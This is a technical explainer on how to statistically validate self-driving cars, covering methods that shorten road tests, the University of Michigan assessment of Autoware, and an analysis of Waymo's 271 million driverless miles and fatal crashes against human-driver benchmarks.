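Developers who lack strong earlier evidence about a vehicle can still try to learn more from each mile, or replace road miles with simulation and staged tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten a road test under ISO 21448 and concluded that no alternative can fully replace road testing. The car supplier Continental funded the review and employs two of its six authors. Continental would benefit from shorter tests, so its interest does not explain this cautious conclusion.

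### Ten ways to shorten a road test

The review rates each method on four criteria. Quantifiability is whether a developer can calculate how many miles the method saves. Threats to validity are assumptions or errors that could make the shorter test misleading. Missing links are data, proofs or procedures that nobody has supplied yet. The last criterion is whether a tester can use the method without access to the system's internals. In the table, "good" is always favorable to the method, and a range means the rating depends on how the developer applies it. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the ratings are subjective.

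| Method | Quantifiability | Threats to validity | Missing links | Use without access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the accepted rate of harm into a rate of hazardous behavior | Good | Fair to good | Good | Good |
| Split the hazardous behavior into a trigger and a response | Good | Fair to good | Fair to good | Poor to good |
| Take credit for redundant subsystems | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
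| Lower the required confidence | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Sequential testing | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Good | Poor to good | Poor to good | Good |
| Choose routes that provoke more failures | Poor to good | Poor | Poor | Fair to good |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Good | Poor to good | Fair | Poor to good |
| Replay recorded drives | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
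| Scenario-based testing | Fair to good | Fair | Fair | Poor to good |

The table includes lowering the confidence level only for completeness, because doing so shortens the test by weakening the claim. Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that proposes it.

Replaying recorded drives through each new software version could save the most miles for a developer who updates often, because the 12-million-mile braking test would not have to restart after every update. But a new camera or mounting position changes the images the system receives, and researchers have no validated way to correct old recordings for that. In 2021 the supplier ZF announced a system for converting old recordings, but it published no details.

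Road testing remains necessary because the substitutes depend on facts that must be measured on the road. A scenario test, for example, needs driving data to show which situations occur and how often, but rare situations can be missing from that data. A situation that occurs once every 100,000 miles on average has a 5% chance of not appearing in 300,000 miles of recordings. If there are 100 such situations, about five will be missing.

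### Testing a more frequent behavior

ISO's braking example counts every unintended braking as a collision, but an annex to the standard lets the developer correct for this with a chain of probabilities. If m1 is the accepted rate of harm, the accepted rate R of the hazardous behavior is

R = m1 / [P(exposure) × P(not controllable) × P(severe)]

P(exposure) is the probability that the behavior occurs where it could cause harm. P(not controllable) is the probability that nobody then prevents the harm, and P(severe) is the probability that the result is serious enough to count.

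In the earlier example, m1 was 0.25 rear-end collisions per million miles. Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of unintended brakings, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions are severe enough to count. These made-up probabilities multiply to 0.01, so R is 25 unintended brakings per million miles. At a consumer's risk of 5%, the zero-failure test shrinks from 12 million miles to 120,000.

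The reduction in miles also makes it practical to allow failures. For a system twice as good as required, a plan that holds both risks at 5% and allows 22 unintended brakings takes about 1.3 million miles, compared with 126 million without the conversion.

The required distance is proportional to the product of the three probabilities, so an error in any of them changes the distance by the same percentage. If drivers behind fail to stop in 20% of cases instead of 10%, the test should cover 240,000 miles. The next table shows what happens if the developer drives 120,000 miles anyway.

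| True product compared with the estimate | Distance needed | Real consumer's risk after 120,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 60,000 miles | 0.25% |
| Equal | 120,000 miles | 5% |
| 1.5 times | 180,000 miles | 14% |
| Twice | 240,000 miles | 22% |
| Three times | 360,000 miles | 37% |

Small errors in the three estimated probabilities compound. If each true probability is a quarter higher than its estimate, their product is almost twice the estimated value, and the consumer's risk is again about 22%.

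Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula ignores uncertainty in the three probabilities. A developer can account for this uncertainty by using an upper confidence bound. If drivers failed to stop in 10 of 100 trials, the 95% upper bound is about 16%, which lengthens the test to nearly 200,000 miles. Because the bound and the road test can each be wrong 5% of the time, the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

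The probabilities can also depend on the system itself. Putze and colleagues raised this problem for systems that drive continuously, because such systems influence which situations they get into. If a car brakes for no reason mostly in dense traffic, another car will be close behind in far more than 20% of those events. Data from older models could then make the test much too short.

Developers can also test what triggers the hazardous behavior. An emergency braking system first predicts a collision and then decides whether to brake. If one false prediction in 50 leads to braking, the limit of 25 brakings per million miles is equivalent to 1,250 false predictions per million miles. A zero-failure test of that limit takes 2,400 miles.

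However, the developer must also know that the figure is one in 50. Measuring it to within 20% takes about 96 unintended brakings, which would take 3.8 million miles to collect at the accepted rate. Betschinske and colleagues suggest running the current software on recordings from earlier vehicles instead. This works only if the developer can show that the false predictions in those recordings resemble the ones the new vehicle will make.

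Redundancy can shorten the test in a similar way, as in the EU guidance's example of two independent faults that must coincide.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A vehicle that has never crashed may have come close many times. Testers can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about unusually large or small values, to estimate from these near misses how often the vehicle would crash. They measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend the curve to the point of contact.

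One common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Suppose a near miss is any encounter in which it falls below 1.5 seconds, and x is how far below it falls. A collision then corresponds to x = 1.5. For a high enough threshold, the theory gives the approximate probability that a near miss goes further than x:

P(further than x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

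The scale σ describes the typical size of x, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the most extreme values become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). Multiplying the probability at x = 1.5 by the rate of near misses gives the crash rate.

Suppose a vehicle has one near miss per 1,000 miles and σ is 0.2 seconds. The table gives the estimated crash rate for three values of ξ.

| Shape ξ | Near misses that become crashes | Crashes per million miles |
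|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 | 3.7 |

A test of 100,000 miles would provide about 100 near misses, and the tester could use them to estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.1. The data would therefore be compatible with all three rows, which range from an almost perfect vehicle to one that crashes about as often as human drivers. The method uses data from driving without crashes, but it needs many near misses to give a usefully precise estimate.

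The method has had some success in real applications. Betschinske and colleagues report that in 2016 and 2017, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied it to records of ordinary driving. The resulting collision estimates agreed with traffic statistics and took far fewer miles than a hypothesis test, but they depended heavily on the researchers' choice of closeness measure. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of near-miss measures, describes a more recent application by Anis and colleagues. They used data from autonomous vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

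The extrapolation is convincing only if crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses, so it suits gradual weaknesses much better than sudden failures. A car that brakes slightly late will have many near misses before it crashes, but a car that fails to recognize an overturned truck may hit the first one it meets at full speed, with no earlier near misses for the tester to extrapolate from.

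### Making danger more common in simulation

Simulation avoids the danger and much of the cost of road testing, but crashes are just as rare in a realistic simulation as on the road. Simulating only dangerous situations gives no information about the overall crash rate, as *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator, points out. Importance sampling solves this problem by making dangerous situations more frequent and then giving each result a lower weight.

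Let P(x) be the natural probability of a situation x, and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The weight is

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

After n runs, the estimated probability of a crash is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of W(x) over all runs that end in a crash

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a dangerous cut-in, in which another car suddenly moves into the lane ahead, and the vehicle crashes in 10% of these. The probability of a crash is then 1 in 100,000 encounters. Estimating it to within 20% with ordinary simulation takes 9.6 million encounters. If the tester makes half of the encounters dangerous cut-ins and counts each crash as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, the estimate is still correct on average and needs only about 1,800 encounters. This reduces the number of encounters by a factor of more than 5,000.

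This saving depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose a second fault makes the vehicle crash in 1 in 100,000 ordinary encounters. This doubles the true crash rate, but the 1,800 runs include only 900 ordinary encounters, so they have a 99% chance of missing the fault. The tester would probably report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan use this method in an independent safety assessment for autonomous vehicles, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). At each moment, their program finds the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest danger and makes that vehicle's dangerous maneuvers up to 3,000 times more likely. The weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights at each moment.

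The program judges which maneuvers are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle under test. It will therefore be least efficient at finding crashes that a human driver would easily avoid, and these are a particular worry with self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude faster, but they do not report a measured speed-up for their own test.

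### Statistics for scenario tests

In scenario-based testing, the tester sets up particular situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, in simulation or on a track. The industry prefers this to driving billions of miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that it lacks both a sound rule for when to stop testing and an estimate of the remaining risk.

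Testers often stop when they have covered a chosen share of the possible situations. That share depends on how they divide continuous quantities such as speed and distance into ranges. Even full coverage does not give a crash rate, because it does not measure how often each kind of situation occurs or how often the vehicle would fail in it.

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, for scenarios drawn at random as they occur in real driving. If the tester groups scenarios into types, this probability is

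θ = the sum over all types of (the type's share of real driving × the probability of failure within that type)

The table gives a made-up example with three types.

| Scenario type | Share of real driving | Probability of failure | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Another car cuts in | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000099 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 0.000050 |

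The total is 0.000158, or about one failure in 6,300 scenarios. A tester who ran each type equally often and reported the overall failure rate would get 1.7%, more than 100 times too high. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds the severity of each crash to a similar calculation and takes the shares from data that vehicles upload as they drive.

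With this definition, scenario tests can follow the same kind of plan as road tests. To show that θ is below 1 in 100,000 at a consumer's risk of 5%, the vehicle must complete about 300,000 randomly drawn scenarios without a failure. The tester then has to convert this limit into a crash rate per mile, which requires knowing how many scenarios occur in a mile.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a minimum number of tests for each group of similar scenarios. Its formula requires about 18,400 tests per group to estimate a success rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The paper applies the 95% confidence to all groups at once, but the formula supports it only for each group separately. A standard correction for 100 groups raises the requirement to about 41,500 tests per group. Even then, a margin of one percentage point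 is far too wide for a vehicle that should fail only once in 100,000 scenarios.

### When scenario tests find more faults

Scenario tests may still be better at finding faults for developers to fix. Zhao and colleagues compared them with mile-based testing, which they treat as a random sample of the scenarios in real driving. Their model has a single fault, which the developer removes completely if a test reveals it. If the fault causes failure with probability q in a random scenario, the expected probability of failure after t random tests and any repair is

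q(1 − q)^t

With scenario tests, the developer chooses how many tests t_i to run of each type i. If each of those tests reveals the fault with probability d_i, the expected probability is

q × the product over all types of (1 − d_i)^(t_i)

Suppose there are 100 scenario types and a budget for 10,000 tests, and a fault affects 1% of the scenarios in one type and none in the others. Running 100 tests of each type has a 63% chance of finding the fault, regardless of how common the affected type is on the road.

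If that type makes up 0.1% of real driving, 10,000 random scenarios have a 10% chance of revealing the fault, so scenario tests are much more likely to find it. If it makes up 20%, random testing is almost certain to reveal the fault, while scenario tests still miss it 37% of the time. A fault in the more common type is also 200 times as likely to cause a failure on the road, so missing it matters far more.

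Which approach is better therefore depends on how common the affected type is in real driving. With tests spread evenly over the types, scenario testing does better in this example if the affected type makes up less than 1% of real driving. Developers don't know in advance which types contain faults, so they have good reason to use both approaches. Counting the faults each approach finds would be a poor way to compare them, because most faults may be too rare to matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

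### Checking a simulator against the road

A scenario test in simulation also needs evidence that the simulator predicts what happens on the road. Simulated drivers don't always behave like real ones. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), drivers in simulated crashes may stay aggressive throughout, make no emergency response or move in physically implausible ways.

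Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that they call risk estimation fidelity. The tester estimates the probability of failure from both simulated and real scenarios, and the simulator qualifies if

P(the two estimates differ by less than ε) > 1 − α

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference and α is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The estimates can differ because of chance in the road or simulated sample, or because of an error in the simulator. More data reduces the effect of chance, but only a better simulator reduces simulator error.

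In their example, "failure" means a near miss, ε is two percentage points and α is 5%. The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The probability that the difference is within two points is 83%, so the simulator does not qualify. With 4,000 simulated scenarios and 102 near misses, the probability rises to 91%, which is still too low. The tester then improves the simulator and sees 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios. The probability is now just over 95%, and the simulator qualifies.

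The tester next runs 50,000 scenarios and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval describes only the simulator. The 500 real scenarios gave a rate of 3.4%, with an interval from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and running more simulations can't narrow that interval. Adjusting the simulator until it qualifies also gives it repeated chances to pass by luck, just as retesting a failed vehicle does.

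The measure is even less useful for crashes. A vehicle would probably have no crashes in 500 real scenarios, and a simulator that never produced any would match that record perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that testers using a small road sample could certify an inaccurate simulator this way. They want testers to combine the measure with evidence about the simulator's physical models and development, and leave a Bayesian method for doing so to future work.

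### The Michigan safety assessment

The University of Michigan's assessment combines scenario tests with accelerated simulation. Liu, Yan and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and revised it in 2026. They tried it mainly on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that they expect to be less capable than commercial systems such as Waymo's.

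The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test (formerly the Driver Licensing Test), covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic or responding to a car that cuts in. For most skills, the testers use recordings of human driving to grade cases by how hard the vehicle must brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a crash. They leave out trivial and impossible cases. The 2026 version has 783 cases, each run three times, and a single collision fails the vehicle on the skill being tested.

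Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in none of those at a crosswalk. The paper's 2025 version also reported six passes, but not for the same skills. Between the two versions, Autoware went from failing to passing on cut-ins and on cars drifting over from the next lane, and from passing to failing on left turns across traffic and on merging into a roundabout. The number of cases also changed for some skills, such as the left turn, which went from 53 to 91. A pass may therefore depend on which cases the testers choose.

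The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. In simulation, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route through Mcity, the university's test track, in traffic that importance sampling had made more dangerous. Its estimated rate was 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the 3.0 for human drivers in Michigan.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the human rate comes from crash records while the simulator also counts impacts below 5 miles per hour. But even if 60% of human crashes were missing from the records, Autoware would still crash about 400 times as often as human drivers. The test also revealed faults, and Autoware's developers fixed one that left the car stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged in.

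Autoware crashed so often that the test barely needed importance sampling. Ordinary simulation would take only about 32,000 miles to estimate its crash rate to within 20%, compared with 32 million miles for a vehicle as safe as human drivers. Importance sampling therefore needs to be shown to work on vehicles that safe.

Passing the Behavioral Competency Test is weak evidence of a vehicle's crash rate, because the testers choose cases to cover a range of difficulty, not in proportion to how often they occur. Their stated 95% confidence also depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will pass similar ones. In the worked example for cut-ins, Liu and colleagues set the probability that there are no hidden failures around a passed case to 100%. But Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that behavior does not always change smoothly between neighboring cases.

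If a vehicle passed all 783 cases, and the cases were a random sample of difficult encounters, the result would show at a consumer's risk of 5% that the vehicle crashes in fewer than 0.38% of such encounters. If such an encounter occurred every 1,000 miles, the limit would be 3.8 crashes per million miles, slightly above the human rate. The real test supports a weaker claim because its cases are not a random sample, nobody has measured their combined frequency, and the crash types they represent make up only 63% of reported crashes in the county.

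The researchers also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving on the track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Even if these cases were a random sample, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26% in such situations.

The Driving Intelligence Test does measure a crash rate, but it has no pass mark, and its result depends on the simulator. Liu and colleagues report that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. However, the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash data, so this agreement is weak evidence that the simulator can predict a new vehicle's crash rate. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the measured crash rate leaves out crashes that begin with the car failing to detect something.

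## Waymo's 271 million driverless miles read as a safety test

Waymo needs substitutes for road miles less than any other developer does. Through June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes on its safety data hub, which it updates about every three months. It released the June figures in late September, when Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) covered them. They were still the latest figures in late November.

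Nobody set a test plan for the whole record before the driving began, so Waymo has neither passed nor failed one. But the record includes the miles driven and the number of failures, which is enough to work out which plans Waymo would have passed.

### The counts behind the percentages

Waymo gives each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 94.8% rarer than among human drivers, or 55 fewer over the same distance. These two figures are enough to recover the counts:

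Crashes expected of human drivers = 55 / 0.948 = 58

Crashes Waymo had = 58 − 55 = 3

The exact upper bound on Waymo's average is the value x at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of three or fewer crashes:

e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6) = 0.05

The solution is 7.75, which is 13% of 58. At 95% confidence, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is therefore at least 87% below the benchmark. The table gives the same calculation for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle and crashes with any reported injury.

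| Failure | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Upper bound for Waymo | Reduction at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 7.8 | 87% |
| Airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 96 | 78% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 207 | 80% |

The same method gives approximate counts for each city. Each cell in the last three columns has Waymo's crashes first and the number expected from human drivers second.

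| City | Miles (millions) | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployment | Any reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 / 9.5 | 28 / 122 | 52 / 180 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 / 32.6 | 26 / 159 | 55 / 553 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 / 10.1 | 19 / 83 | 58 / 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 / 3.6 | 5 / 49 | 11 / 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 / 1.9 | 2 / 24 | 7 / 56 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes there. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on that city's benchmark. Without San Francisco, the reduction is 73%.

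### The plans that the record would have passed

In Waymo's comparison, human drivers average 0.214 serious crashes per million miles, which can serve as the requirement rate m1. Waymo had three such crashes in 271 million miles, so it would have passed any fixed plan that allows three or more and ends within that distance, no matter when the crashes happened. The distances in the table are based on a constant m1, although this rate shifted somewhat as the fleet spread to new cities.

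| Plan | Allowed failures | Miles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure test, 5% consumer's risk | 0 | 14 million | Depends on the date of the first serious crash |
| Shortest plan allowing three failures, 5% consumer's risk | 3 | 36 million | Pass |
| Military plan, ratio 3, risks near 10% | 5 | 44 million | Pass |
| Military plan, ratio 2, risks near 10% | 13 | 88 million | Pass |
| Fixed plan, ratio 2, both risks 5% | 22 | 147 million | Pass |
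| Military plan, ratio 1.5, risks of 10% to 12% | 36 | 211 million | Pass |
| Wald's test, ratio 2, both risks 10% | Varies | 21 to 40 million | Pass |

At this ratio and these risks, Wald's test can't reject a vehicle before its fourth failure, so Waymo would have passed it within 40 million miles. Waymo's result is uncertain only on the zero-failure test, which a fleet with Waymo's overall rate of serious crashes would pass 86% of the time.

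Waymo passes by a very wide margin. It could have had 45 serious crashes over the full 271 million miles and still met a consumer's risk of 5%.

But the fleet passed late. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses mileage figures of about 10 million by the end of 2023 and 50 million by the end of 2024. On those figures, the fleet would have reached 36 million miles in the second half of 2024, about four years after Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix. By then, passengers and other road users had faced the risk that a test before release should rule out.

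Waymo uses its safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether software is ready for release. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that those decisions were sound. This is reasonable, but the public record therefore supports the release decisions only in hindsight. A regulator could still use that record to decide whether a fleet may grow.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's own researchers built the benchmarks, starting with *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). They take crash data from state police records and mileage from public estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and count crashed vehicles rather than crashes.

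To account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so any that are missing from police records make its advantage look smaller than it is.

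The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Waymo divides each city into small areas and calculates

Benchmark = the sum over all areas of (the area's share of Waymo's miles × the human crash rate there)

Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times elsewhere, and do a tenth of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.4. If a robotaxi fleet does half its driving downtown, its human benchmark is 4. Weighting the benchmark by where the fleet drives is the right comparison for a fleet that goes where customers are, but it makes the benchmark harder for an outsider to check. Waymo publishes the crash counts and mileage for each area so that others can repeat the calculation.

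Waymo's crash data in the comparison come from the reports that federal rules require. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either. For serious injuries, it relies on the police report and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report.

Waymo's count of three could therefore be missing some serious crashes. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (2026), Texas injury lawyer Angel Reyes reports four Waymo entries in the federal file between June 2025 and July 2026 labeled as serious injury with hospitalization. If none of these four were among Waymo's three, the total would be seven, and the upper bound would rise from 13% to 23% of the human rate.

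Waymo also chooses which results to feature. In June 2025 it refocused the hub on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), and these are also the outcomes on which it does best. The company's first peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles. It found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The change is defensible because severe crashes matter more and people report them more reliably. Waymo still offers the figures for minor crashes as a download.

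### How Waymo calculates its margins of error

Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals at 95% confidence for its crash rates. The upper and lower limits each have a 2.5% chance of error, so the upper limit is slightly higher than the one-sided bound above. For three serious crashes, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes.

The percentage reductions also have to allow for chance in the human data. If Waymo has x crashes in T miles and human drivers have y in H miles, Waymo treats x as the result of x + y trials, each of which could have produced a Waymo crash or a human one. The Clopper-Pearson method, an exact interval for proportions, gives a range for the probability p that a crash is Waymo's. Each end of that range converts into a ratio of crash rates:

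Waymo's rate / human rate = (p / (1 − p)) × (H / T)

Human drivers cover so many miles that their data add almost no uncertainty to the comparison. Waymo shows that once the human data exceed 100 million miles, additional miles barely change the interval.

The intervals leave out a far larger uncertainty, which is the share of crashes that go unreported. The 32% figure is a national estimate from several sources. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily put a margin of error on this estimate and that the true share may differ between cities. The intervals also assume that crashes are independent. They cover only random variation in the number of crashes, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the benchmark is right.

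### The Insurance Institute's comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. They built their own human benchmark. To deal with minor crashes, they read the descriptions of crashes involving automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

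The analysis started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents. Removing those on private property, those under manual control and those that were not really crashes left 736. Of these, 159, or 22%, were judged definitely or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent than for human drivers.

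The weak point, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, is their judgment about which crashes to count. They set aside 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if 139 of those, or 45%, were crashes that people normally report. That seems unlikely, but smaller errors are possible. Among all the crashes they judged too minor, 16% had some sign of police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its crash rate would be 44% below the human rate instead of 68%. But they may also have counted too many crashes, since only 68% of those they judged clearly reportable showed any police involvement.

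Austin is the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 3% higher in the paper and 4% higher in IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had two crashes in about 560,000 miles there, and human drivers would average 1.9 over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the Austin result is no evidence for or against the cars. Waymo's later data for the city are much more informative, with 11 injury crashes where 68 were expected.

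The institute's human crash rates can also be used to check Waymo's benchmark. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate is only 1.27. Waymo's correction for underreporting explains part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS averages over the whole urban area while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive.

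A skeptic could apply the lower IIHS rates to Waymo's newer record, with no correction for unreported crashes or location. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes over the same miles in the four cities that IIHS covered. Waymo had 176, which is 53% fewer, and at least 47% fewer at 95% confidence. This comparison is tilted against Waymo because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported injuries for human drivers. The choice of benchmark therefore greatly affects the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

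This check is not fully independent, because the mileage and the crash descriptions both come from Waymo. Insurance claims are another source. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million driverless miles that found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with the latest generation of human-driven cars, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. The insurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo.

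### Deaths

Driverless Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by August 2026. The first was a multi-vehicle crash in San Francisco in January 2025, 19 days after the IIHS study period ended. NBC Bay Area reported that it was the first fatal crash involving any driverless car. Early reports did not blame the Waymo.

In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning right. According to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025), another vehicle struck the rider less than a second later and drove away. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Police told FOX 4 that a car hit a man outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*).

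Reyes found no record establishing that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. But a test against the overall human rate has to count them regardless of fault, because that rate includes drivers who were not to blame. The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five cities, so the 271.3 million miles include two fatal crashes.

The IIHS data offer a roughly comparable benchmark. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on the same kinds of road, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average 6.0 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The table shows how much the result depends on a single crash.

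| Fatal crashes counted | Chance of so few at the human rate | Upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 79% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 105% |
| 3 | 15% | 130% |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo narrowly fails the test at a consumer's risk of 5%. It would pass with one, and the Tempe crash arguably shouldn't count. According to Reyes's summary of Waymo's federal report, the car made its turn in a parking lot, and IIHS excludes parking lots from both sides of its comparison.

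Nobody appears to have published a significance test for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for one and does not list deaths separately. IIHS found no deaths in the 50 million miles it studied, but a fleet with human drivers' death rate would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's shortest test, but that test allows no deaths. A fleet with two deaths would have to drive about 578 million miles to pass at RAND's national rate, or 286 million at the urban rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. RAND's rate counts people killed on all US roads, while the urban rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets, which is much closer to what Waymo's record measures. However, the urban rate is not weighted by where Waymo drives. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*,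 by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, provides better figures for the 50 largest US urban areas and is meant for future comparisons.

At its recent pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have reached 286 million in late July. If there was no third fatal crash in the five cities by then, someone watching the total could have made the error of repeated looks by stopping there and announcing a significant result.

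The 95% reduction in serious crashes also doesn't imply a 95% reduction in deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious, so two of its three serious crashes may be the two fatal ones. The counts by city, one serious crash in the Phoenix area and two in the Bay Area, are consistent with this. Among human drivers, only about one in ten serious crashes is fatal.

Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, but only 82% when it replaced the other driver. According to accounts so far, the deaths on Waymo's real record happened in crashes that another driver started, which the software is less able to prevent.

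### Changing software and repeated looks

Waymo's total combines every software version since its driverless service began. Jang, who studies how to price insurance for driverless vehicles, argues that each release changes the risk abruptly, so Waymo's software in mid-2023 and mid-2024 should not count as the same driver. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each part to detect a difference.

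That reply is true of individual releases, but the record is now long enough to test half a year by itself, using earlier versions of the hub. At the end of 2025, Waymo listed 35 fewer serious crashes, a 92% reduction. It later listed 47 fewer through March 2026, a 94% reduction.

| Data through | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
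| December 2025 | 170.7 | 38 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 50 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

Waymo apparently added 100 million miles in six months without another serious crash, while human drivers would have averaged about 20 over that distance. Those miles alone would pass the 14-million-mile zero-failure test seven times, so the good record can't depend on miles driven by older software. A new release could still be worse than earlier ones, and it would need 14 million miles without a serious crash to show even that it was no worse than human drivers. The fleet now drives that far in about four weeks.

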